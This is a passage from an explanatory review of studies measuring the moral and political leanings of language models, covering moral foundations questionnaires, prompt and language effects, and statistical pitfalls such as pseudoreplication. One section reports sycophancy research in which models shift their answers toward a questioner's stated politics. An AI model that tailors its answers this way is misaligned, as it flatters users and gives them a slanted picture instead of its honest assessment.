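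The MFQ-2 came from Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), who found that "fairness" had combined two concerns. *Equality* means that people should get the same, and *proportionality* means that they should get what they earn. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), liberals valued care and equality more, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A high fairness score on the older questionnaire could therefore reflect either equality or proportionality.

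Respondents judge the act in each vignette, and a foundation's score is the average rating of its vignettes. Judging particular acts avoids a weakness of the relevance items, which Graham and colleagues describe as measuring people's theories of their own moral judgment. For example, someone may call loyalty highly relevant and still excuse the employee's jokes.

### Kirgis's test of 21 models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. He sent each vignette in a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. For most models, he averaged ten answers per vignette. For the xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he averaged the three most probable ratings, weighted by their probabilities. He then subtracted the average human rating for each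 vignette from the model's rating and averaged these differences for each foundation.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. The set also includes harmless breaches of social norms, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Most models rated these at almost zero, but the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did.

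Kirgis describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant. The low ratings on the binding foundations fit that description fairly well, though he suggests the loyalty result could also arise because many loyalty vignettes set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. The fairness result is weaker evidence of a liberal slant because the fairness vignettes concern cheating and free riding, and their makers deliberately left out racial and gender inequality. These vignettes are closer to proportionality than to equality, and conservatives value proportionality more than liberals do.

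Kirgis also analysed the one-line justifications that models gave for their ratings. xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But his measure treats talk of loyalty and betrayal alike so, as with the sermons, it doesn't show whether the writer supported or rejected a foundation's values.

Kirgis claims that models' answers move away from people's as the models become more capable. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of answers varies most, to place the models and the average person on a two-dimensional map. For almost every company, the larger and newer models were further from the average person. Their answers had shifted towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the average person, as did the other companies'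 smaller and earlier models.

This trend is preliminary. Kirgis read it from the map without a statistical test. His appendix also describes an analysis of 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which does not match the 21 models and 116 vignettes in the main text. The human baseline is narrower than his phrase "nationally representative" implies. Its ratings came from people aged 18 to 40 in an online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and only about 30 people rated each vignette.

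A model's distance from the average person is also hard to interpret without knowing how far real people are from that average. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) takes this into account. It compares six open models with 1,282 Norwegians using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to a gap in a direction where people vary a lot. With five foundations, the respondents' own squared distances from their average must average almost exactly 5. Google's Gemma 4 scored 3.65 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 6.26. Gemma's care score was about six points above the human mean on a scale from 6 to 36, yet by this measure the model was closer to the centre than the average respondent. Kirgis gives no comparable figure, so it is unclear whether his newer models have moved beyond the usual range of human views or only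 from the middle to an ordinary liberal position.

### Does the scale measure the same thing in a model?

An instrument has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One test is whether scores that should correlate actually do. In the Norwegian sample, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups of foundations were weaker, from 0.08 to 0.37.

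Kirgis looked for the same pattern across models using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two foundations. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated strongly with one another, as the theory predicts. Care and fairness did not, but care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority. Kirgis considers this partial support for using the theory on models. He suggests that care doesn't fit the predicted pattern because every company tries hard to prevent toxic output.

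A more basic reason to expect a different pattern is that factor analysis, the method behind such scales, finds groups of items on which respondents differ together. Its results therefore describe how a particular population varies, and models don't vary for the same reasons as people, who differ in upbringing, temperament and religion. Suppose all companies trained their models to be equally strict about cheating, but some trained theirs much harder than others to avoid cruel and sexual content. The stricter models would rate both care and purity violations more severely, so care and purity would correlate across models. Care and fairness would not, because the models would hardly differ on fairness. This could happen even if each model made sensible judgments about all three.

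General severity could also produce some of the correlations in Kirgis's data. A model that picks high numbers for every vignette will score high on every foundation, which raises all the correlations, so those among the binding foundations support the theory less than they appear to. The lack of a correlation between care and fairness is also uncertain, because there were only 21 models. Even if the models were independent and showed the Norwegian correlation of 0.61, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.82.

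Researchers disagree about the structure of moral foundations even in people. Graham and colleagues found that five factors fitted their data better than one, two or three. But Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the MFQ on large samples and found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately. Their analysis kept care and fairness unchanged but split the three binding foundations into five, including separate loyalties to clan and country. The correlation between care and fairness is the one Kirgis did not find in models, even though these two foundations may be the more stable part of the structure in people.

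A more basic problem is that some models do not respond to the content of the questions. Andersen and Dichas used the questionnaire's two attention checks, items that attentive people rate low in one case and high in the other. Three of the six models failed. Their ratings barely varied, yet their foundation scores were close to the human averages, so comparing averages alone would have made them look very human. Another model, Qwen3-8B, passed 99% of the time with the usual numbering of the options but only 30% of the time with the numbering reversed. When prompted to answer as a typical Norwegian survey respondent, it passed about 98% of the time with the reversed numbering. For this model, the instruction to play a person seems to have produced the coherent answers that the questionnaire measured.

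Flat answers may also distort political comparisons, because the typical conservative profile is fairly flat. Suppose liberals average 3.8 on care and fairness and 1.8 on the other three foundations, while conservatives average 3 on all five. A model that answers 3 to everything would match the conservatives exactly and differ from the liberals by a total of 5.2 points. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of total to compare early models with people. Most versions of GPT-3, and Google's PaLM, were closest to conservatives, the opposite of Kirgis's result. The researchers suggested a slight conservative bias in the training data. Flat answering could also explain the result, though nobody has established that it does.

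Research on models' internal workings has produced more favourable results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the foundations correspond to separable directions in the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. This is evidence that models distinguish betrayal from cruelty, but a model could do that without giving loyalty any weight in its answers. It may also be hard to strengthen one foundation without strengthening others. When Andersen and Dichas added a "loyalty" direction to Gemma's computations, the model's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but its authority score rose by 8.4 and its purity score by 5.9. They built that direction from a single pair of sentences, so a better method might isolate loyalty.

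### Giving a model moral values and testing its politics

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested the link between morality and politics by experiment. They gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire, told each model that these answers described its own moral orientation, and then gave it the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The answers endorsed a value in one condition and rejected it in the other. The table shows the average score under endorsement minus the average under rejection, so positive numbers mean that scores were further to the economic right, or more authoritarian, when the answers endorsed the value.

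| Value | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

The results for the moral foundations match what Graham and colleagues found in people. More surprisingly, 11 of the 12 models were further to the economic right when they endorsed utilitarianism than when they rejected it, whereas Graham's team associated weighing consequences with liberals and deontology with conservatives.

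Most models stayed on the libertarian left despite these shifts. Only one crossed the centre of the economic axis, and two crossed the centre of the social axis. Each shift is the difference between a model's scores when endorsing and when rejecting utilitarianism, not its movement from its usual position. For example, a model that normally scores −4 on the economic axis might score −3 when endorsing utilitarianism and −5.35 when rejecting it, which would give the average shift of 2.35.

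Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models associate utilitarianism with efficient markets and central regulation. The choice of dilemmas is a simpler explanation for the social shift. The utilitarian profile consisted of answers to six scenarios based on historical events, including torturing a kidnapping suspect, throwing ten people off an overcrowded lifeboat and infecting a boy with smallpox to test a vaccine. Approving of these acts shows support for instrumental harm but is weak evidence of impartial beneficence. A model that has just "approved" of police torture may well give harsher answers about crime and punishment.

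The team's other tests fit this explanation. When six statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale replaced the scenarios, the economic shift fell to 1.05 and the social shift rose to 4.01. When the prompt only told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected utilitarianism, the average shifts were 1.29 and 1.03. The models also agreed much less on direction, with a score that fell from 0.75 to 0.22, where 1 means that all models move the same way. The political effect of "utilitarianism" therefore depends heavily on how the prompt presents it.

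The shifts grew to 3.50 and 4.60 when the prompt had the model act as a political strategist choosing answers to attract a utilitarian voter. A strategist has reason to exaggerate, so these answers may reflect a stereotype of the voter more than the voter's likely views.

Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people from Britain and the United States, and compared 30 who mostly endorsed the utilitarian choices with 30 who mostly rejected them. The endorsers were 0.77 points further right on the economic axis and 1.86 points further towards the authoritarian end, though both groups were on the libertarian left. These differences are in the same direction as the models' shifts, but the economic gap is only a third as large, and the team reports no test of whether it could be due to chance.

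### Why one score cannot replace the other

Moral and political scores partly overlap because the tests cover some of the same topics. The MFQ has items on respect for authority and sexual purity, and the Political Compass Test has propositions about discipline, religion and sex. If a model endorses those MFQ items and then agrees with the related propositions, its social score will rise even if it has no broader political outlook. The large shifts in social score for authority and purity therefore partly reflect models answering similar questions in similar ways.

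Moral values do not determine the answer to a political question when the two do not overlap in content. Two people who care equally about the poor can disagree about rent control because they expect it to affect the housing supply differently. A model's answer on rent control may likewise depend more on the economics it has learned than on its score on the care foundation.

The links that do exist in people may not hold in models. Besides giving GPT-3 the questionnaire, Abdulhai and colleagues prompted it to prioritize one foundation and then asked it to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave 39% less when prompted to prioritize care than when prompted to prioritize loyalty, although the ordinary meaning of "care" would suggest the opposite. GPT-3 is an old model and the experiment used only 20 runs per prompt, but the result illustrates the risk of inferring one kind of answer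 from another.

Kirgis's "liberal slant" is an inference of this kind, from ratings of cheating and disloyalty to a position in American politics. The political questionnaires and writing tasks described earlier also found that most models lean left, which makes the inference more plausible, but the evidence for that lean comes from those tests rather than from the moral ratings. Similarly, if ten Chinese and ten American models differed in their loyalty scores, that would not establish that they differ on taxes or immigration. Testing that would require questions about those issues.

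## Whether a leaning is stable

Most of the scores described so far come from asking each question in only one way. A leaning is *stable* if it stays the same under changes that should make no political difference, such as rewording a question, reordering the answers, translating the questionnaire or hinting at who is asking. One view is that a model has no stable leaning and forms each answer from whatever the prompt contains, so a score reflects the prompt as much as the model.

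If leanings are stable, a model's scores should vary little across prompts compared with the gaps between models, and the models should keep their order. If models build answers afresh, harmless changes to the prompt should move scores about as far as switching to another model does, and scores should shift in the direction of cues in the prompt. A model may also fall between these cases, reliably leaning left by default and just as reliably giving conservative answers to conservatives.

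### Changing who seems to be asking

Language models tend to adapt their answers to the user's apparent views, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much this affects political questionnaires. Their six models leaned left on the Political Compass Test, Pew's Political Typology and the American Trends Panel questions when the prompt had no introduction. The researchers then repeated the first two instruments and the 500 panel questions on which the parties differ most, this time under six conditions. One condition again had no introduction, and in the other five, a sentence before the question presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at a progressive think tank, a researcher at a conservative think tank, or a university researcher auditing AI. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

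The table gives the share of the 500 questions on which a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Each range runs from the lowest share for any model to the highest.

| Asker | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test. On the simple scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to +0.73, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50. Claims to be a think-tank researcher had similar but weaker effects, and a claim to be a university researcher changed each model's share by no more than five percentage points.

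A progressive asker shifted the models' answers much less than a conservative one did. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the answers moved an average of 0.081 to the right for a conservative and 0.010 to the left for a progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel describe the first shift as eight times larger, but the exact ratio means little because the second is so close to zero. When they added three more replicates of each answer, the average leftward shift disappeared. The rightward shift hardly changed, so chance in the models' sampling does not explain it.

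### Flattery, a ceiling or an adjustable lean

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual prompt is not neutral. They think models infer that a researcher is asking, assume that this person would like a left-wing answer, and partly adjust to that. To test this, they had each model name the option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, then give its own answer. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. That first figure was 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

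Another possible explanation for the 75% is that a model that knows nothing about the asker simply names the answer it would give anyway. The models' own default answers were nearer to Democrats' on a similar share of questions. Another test also fits the researchers' reading poorly. When models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the asker's average perceived ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

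The difference between the effects of the two partisan askers may be mostly a ceiling effect. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 74% of questions can rise by at most 26 points but can fall by 74. Based on the midpoint of each range in the table, the progressive asker produced about 58% of the largest possible rise and the conservative asker about 61% of the largest possible fall, so the two effects are nearly equal on this measure. The distance measure has a limit too, since it can't reach zero when a model picks one option and Democrats spread their answers over several. A model that started on the left for any reason would probably show the same asymmetry.

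Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling fits their data, but they also see signs of accommodation in the differences between models. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80 across six models (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.98). However, the introduction read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could take as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. If all six did so, they would finish in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would have moved furthest, producing the same pattern. The researchers accept that instruction-following probably played some part, but they argue that committed left-leaning models would then have resisted more. That does not follow, since a model can lean strongly left by default and still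 play any role it is given.

The best evidence for a real but adjustable lean comes from askers with no stated politics. The team introduced the 30 most partisan questions as coming from an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. Compared with no introduction, these askers changed the models' average distance from Democrats' answers by +0.035, −0.008 and +0.032. The conservative Republican changed it by +0.469 on the same questions. The left lean therefore persists across ordinary askers, and the default score reasonably describes how these models answer such questions when the asker states no politics, but it is a poor guide to how they answer a self-declared conservative.

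No one yet knows how much of the default lean is flattery. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they have no fully neutral prompt to compare with, and any prompt may suggest some kind of asker. A more informative experiment would separate the asker's identity from the answer the asker wants, for example with a prompt in which a conservative asks for the best case against conservative views.

### How to split the variance

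The asker is only one of the things that can move a score. To compare several of them, researchers use *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in a set of scores into parts. The simplest version treats each score as a sum:

*yₘₚₗ* = *μ* + *aₘ* + *bₚ* + *cₗ* + *eₘₚₗ*

Here *yₘₚₗ* is the score of model *m* under prompt *p* in language *l*, and *μ* is the average of all the scores. The model effect *aₘ* is that model's average score minus *μ*. The prompt effect *bₚ* and the language effect *cₗ* are defined the same way, and *eₘₚₗ* is the remainder. A factor's share of the variance is the sum of its squared effects, counted once for every score, divided by the sum of the squared differences between the scores and *μ*.

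Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in three languages, four times each. They used one prompt, so *bₚ* drops out. These are the average economic scores, with the row and column averages added:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
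| GPT-3.5 | −5.651 | −3.526 | −0.870 | −3.349 |
| GPT-4o | −5.683 | −5.745 | −6.620 | −6.016 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.714 | −5.808 | −7.433 | −6.318 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.276 | −6.276 | −5.964 | −6.172 |
| Mistral Large | −4.870 | −6.589 | −6.183 | −5.881 |
| Average | −5.639 | −5.589 | −5.414 | −5.547 |

GPT-3.5's model effect is −3.349 − (−5.547), or +2.198, and the effect of French is +0.133. Adding the French effect to −3.349 gives a predicted score of −3.216 for GPT-3.5 in French. The actual score is −0.870, which leaves +2.346 unexplained. Repeating this for all 15 scores gives a model share of 54%, a language share of 0.4% and a leftover share of 45%.

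Language can shift a model's score even when the language effect is small, because that effect includes only the shift that the models have in common. French moved GPT-3.5 to the right but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to the left, so the shifts largely cancelled out. When the effect of one factor depends on another like this, statisticians call it an *interaction*. In this simple formula, interactions end up in the leftover part along with chance, but replicates can separate the two. GPT-3.5 scored 4.78 points further right in French than in English, and that difference had a standard deviation of only 1.09 points across the four runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

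The shares of variance also depend on which models are in the table. Without GPT-3.5, the model share falls from 54% to 7% and the language share rises from 0.4% to 38%, although the other scores are unchanged. A claim that "the model explains most of the variance" therefore applies to a particular set of models and range of prompts.

### Wording and answer order

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* reports the highest shares of variance explained by differences between models, at 88% to 96% depending on the axis. It gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar web tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each with an identical prompt. On the compass, 25 of the 26 models scored in the libertarian left. Economic scores correlated strongly across questionnaires, at 0.91 to 0.92. The compass's social axis was less consistent. It correlated at 0.72 with the SapplyValues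 score for cultural progressivism but at only 0.03 with its score for authority, so a model that scores as "authoritarian" on one test may not do so on the other.

Repeating an identical prompt shows only how much a model's answers vary by chance. To test the effect of wording, the team gave a smaller set of seven models the questionnaires under ten different introductions and ran a two-way analysis of variance on model and introduction. The model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance on the five axes in the paper's main table, and the introduction for less than 2%. On the authority axis, which is included in an appendix, the model accounted for 73%.

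This is good evidence that trivial rewording makes little difference, but the test was easy to pass. The introductions were near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Every prompt also described the task as a political attitude survey for academic research, and the propositions never changed.

Rewording the propositions has a much larger effect than changing the introduction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased the English questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back, which altered 53 of the 62 items. On the new version, the English economic scores of four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, changing the introduction gave economic scores with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Levy Yeyati's team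 ran the two versions in separate sessions, and translating into German and back can alter meaning as well as wording, so the movement can't all be attributed to phrasing. But it is consistent with Himmelreich's trolley experiments, where describing the scenario in full raised GPT-4o's "yes" answers from 14% to 100%.

Debevc and colleagues varied many features of their prompts at once, combining 14 languages, six kinds of framing, five wordings of the instruction, two layouts, four sets of answer labels (such as capital letters or numbers) and four arrangements of the options. That makes 13,440 combinations before any persona is added. The team chose 300 for each model by Latin hypercube sampling, which ensures that every setting of every feature appears about equally often.

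The four arrangements reverse the order of the answers, the order of their labels, both or neither. Averaging over them cancels a preference for the first option or for the letter A. The arrangement had a statistically clear effect on both axes in all seven models larger than Gemma 3 1B. Putting the options before the question also moved scores, though less than changing the language did. A score from one fixed order therefore partly reflects the model's response to the format as well as its leaning.

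Debevc and colleagues also separate two kinds of instability. If *C* is a model's score and *s* is the prompt, then

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

where Var is the variance and E the average. The first term is how much the score would vary if the same prompt were repeated, averaged over prompts. The second is how much the expected score moves from one prompt to another.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt but tends to increase the variation between wordings. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. At a temperature of 1, the two wordings give nearly the same average answer. Near zero, the model almost always agrees under the first wording and disagrees under the second. In the team's larger models, total variation stayed roughly constant as the temperature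 changed. A researcher who uses a single prompt at temperature zero will get the same answer every time and may wrongly take this for a stable leaning.

Reasoning before answering made scores steadier. In matched English tests of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on typically cut the standard deviation across prompts by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic one. It also shifted the measured position, moving economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average. The two modes used different sampling settings, which may account for part of both changes.

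### Does a leaning carry over between languages?

In tests by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Widely used languages did not consistently shift scores less than smaller ones, and Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift a score about as much as French or German. When the team told models to play political roles, the roles usually kept their relative positions on the compass in every language. The researchers infer that models apply a broadly shared political map, which translation and language-specific habits distort a little.

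In the results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, too, a model's side was more stable than its exact position. All five models were on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side. But switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and axis. Some reversals involved near ties, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.064 points apart on the social axis in English. Others were large, such as Mistral Large going from 0.8 points to the right of GPT-3.5 on the economic axis in English to 5.3 points to its left in French.

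The official translations might have caused these shifts, so the team made new Spanish and French versions with DeepL, a machine translator. Of the 13 shifts that had held up when the team resampled the items, 12 held up again, in the same direction. The paraphrased questionnaires were a harder test. With them, GPT-3.5's move of 2.1 points to the economic right in Spanish disappeared, while most of its move in French remained. A different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models. A statement such as "this model is further right in Spanish" may therefore be true on one questionnaire but not another.

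An earlier study, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025), found much less variation. It used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. It first screened 15 models for consistency under rewording and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests. Across those six, none of the other languages differed significantly from English in overall left-right stance. Answers did differ on particular issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did.

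Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. A model whose answers flip when a statement is reworded will probably also flip when it is translated, and Weeber and colleagues had removed such models. They also reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, which hides a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" that would change a compass score. Their overall comparison looked for shifts common to all the models, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in the table above. They also tested each model separately and found few significant differences, but some issues had fewer than 30 statements, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 passed the screening and still moved most in the later study.

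Weeber and colleagues then trained two of their models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or more right-wing. The models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages. This is some of the best evidence that a model does not form separate political opinions in each language, since separate opinions would not have moved together. The result is compatible with the later findings, because a shift common to all languages can leave existing differences between them in place.

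Written answers show a less orderly pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues had their 11 models write ten supporting, ten opposing and ten neutral texts on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier on the supporting and opposing texts, then used it to place the neutral texts on a scale between the two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, topic for 26% and the model for only 12%. Almost all of the language share was an interaction with topic, so no language shifted texts towards the same side on every topic.

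The small model share seems to contradict *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* because the two studies measure different things. Amayuelas and colleagues compare each model's neutral texts with the same model's arguments for and against. If everything one model wrote on a topic were further left than another model's texts, the two could still have the same neutral point, because each is measured against its own arguments. The method therefore removes much of the difference between models that a questionnaire records.

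The systematic part was also only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was variation among neutral texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the prompts, because the split stayed the same at a temperature of zero. But the prompts differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they covered, as well as in wording, and a news article about cutting emissions may reasonably have a different balance from an article about another part of climate policy. Some of the 88% is probably measurement error too, since the classifier often had trouble telling individual "for" and "against" texts apart. Whatever the causes, one neutral text is weak evidence of a model's usual position.

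The models did share a pattern across languages and topics. On average, each model had a correlation of 0.61 with the mean of the other ten. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no common direction of movement, but a questionnaire total could hide such a pattern by adding up topics on which a language shifts answers in opposite directions. The agreement could also come from the prompts, because all 11 models received the same translated phrases. A second, independent translation would show whether the pattern comes from the languages or from those particular phrases.

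## What counts as one observation

The Swedish election study collected about 148,000 texts from only six models writing about 107 proposals. Anyone who tests whether models differ has to decide which of these numbers is the sample size. The *unit of analysis* is what a test counts as one independent observation, such as an answer, an item, a model or a developer. *Pseudoreplication* means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. It makes an estimate look more precise than it is, so a difference that arose by chance can look real.

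*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a researcher who draws 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The answers may be separate random draws, but they all come from the same trained network. Such answers can still be the right sample for a narrower claim. Himmelreich's 1,000 trolley answers, for instance, were good evidence of how often GPT-4o said yes to one prompt on one day.

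| Claim | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o usually says yes to this prompt | Answer |
| Claude is to the left of Grok on American policy questions | Item |
| Large models are more utilitarian than small ones | Model |
| Chinese companies' models differ from American companies' models | Developer, or at least model |

One way to identify the unit is to ask what a second researcher would have to collect afresh to test the same claim. To check the claim about Claude and Grok, they would need new questions for the same two models, whereas the claim about Chinese companies would require new models, preferably from companies the first study left out.

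### How much repeated answers add

Suppose a researcher puts each item to a model *n* times. Let *r* be the correlation between two answers to the same item. It is near 1 if the model nearly always answers an item the same way, and near 0 if answers to the same item are no more alike than answers to different items. The variance of the average score is then larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

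1 + *r*(*n* − 1).

Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. It arises because the answers are correlated, so each one contributes its own variance plus a fraction *r* of that variance for each of the other *n* − 1 answers. With 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 19, or 18.1. The 20 answers therefore carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers (20/18.1).

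*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models with 225 short scenarios, running most models 30 times per scenario at a temperature of zero. Counting every run would have given 6,750 observations for each of these models, but the runs were almost identical, so the design effect was close to 30. Counting them all would therefore have made the *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The team instead averaged the runs for each scenario and counted each scenario as one observation.

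Repeating a question helps more when the model's answers to it vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the probability of one of two answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The correlation between repeats is then one third. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it.

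### Comparing two named models

If two models answer the same items, the researcher should subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences, which is called a *paired design*. Some items draw left-wing answers from nearly every model, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

Suppose two models answer 100 policy questions several times each. Model A takes the left-wing side 62% of the time and model B 55%, and for both models the share varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Each average has a standard error of 30/√100, or 3 points. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

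√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *c*),

where *c* is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. Ignoring the pairing amounts to setting *c* to zero, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 15. If the correlation is really 0.8, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from 3 to 11. The same answers now establish a difference that the unpaired analysis missed.

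Items can also come in groups. OpenAI's 500 questions cover 100 topics in five versions each, and Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics in nine tasks each. A model that treats one side badly in an essay about gun control may well do so in a story about gun control, so the second result partly repeats the first. If results on the same topic correlate at 0.5, the design effect for Anthropic's pairs is 5, and the 1,350 pairs carry about as much information as 270 independent pairs.

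*Clustered standard errors* correct for this without anyone having to guess the correlation. The researcher takes each item's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each topic, squares the totals, adds the squares, divides by the square of the number of items and takes the square root. Here is a small invented example, in which each topic has two questions:

| Topic | A minus B on each question | Deviations from the average (0.1) | Total for the topic |
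|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Taxes | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Abortion | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Climate | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The squared totals add up to 0.32. Dividing by 8² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.07, compared with about 0.05 if the eight questions were independent. If the deviations within a topic had pointed in opposite directions, they would have cancelled out and the clustered figure would have been smaller. (Four topics are far too few for a real analysis.)

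The correction can be large. On a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. A political questionnaire in several languages has the same structure as the mathematics test, because it repeats the same items in each language.

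Miller also calculates that a paired test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The correct number is about 727, because of an arithmetic error: with the variances and the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. Either number is far more than the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test.

### Would other questions give the same result?

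These formulas treat the items as a sample from a larger set of questions the researcher might have asked. Forgetting this leads to the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are real, but they apply only to the words tested. Recruiting more people would only give a more precise measure of the chance difference in difficulty between the nouns and verbs on each list.

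Ball and his co-authors found the same problem when they asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 fruits. It was right 61% of the time under one wording and 89% under another, with 500 lists for each. In lists of 20 words, it was right 48% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", but only 30% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about four points, but it covers only chance differences between lists, not the effect of changing the wording or the listed words. Newer models may count perfectly well, but the reasoning about margins of error still holds.

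Whether to treat items as a sample again depends on the claim. "Model A scores to the left of model B on the Political Compass Test" is a claim about 62 fixed propositions, and enough repeats could settle it almost exactly. "Model A is to the left of model B" is a claim about political questions in general, so the uncertainty has to include the choice of propositions. Even then, the standard error understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random draw and the makers of a questionnaire choose its items by hand. The parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues collected come closer to a complete and well-defined set of questions.

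### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

When a study compares kinds of model, the models themselves are also a sample. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, asked whether models from China and the United States share the values of people in those countries. They gave the MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, to ten models from each country. Each model answered 20 times, and they averaged the runs, so the repeats did not inflate the sample. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants in an earlier study.

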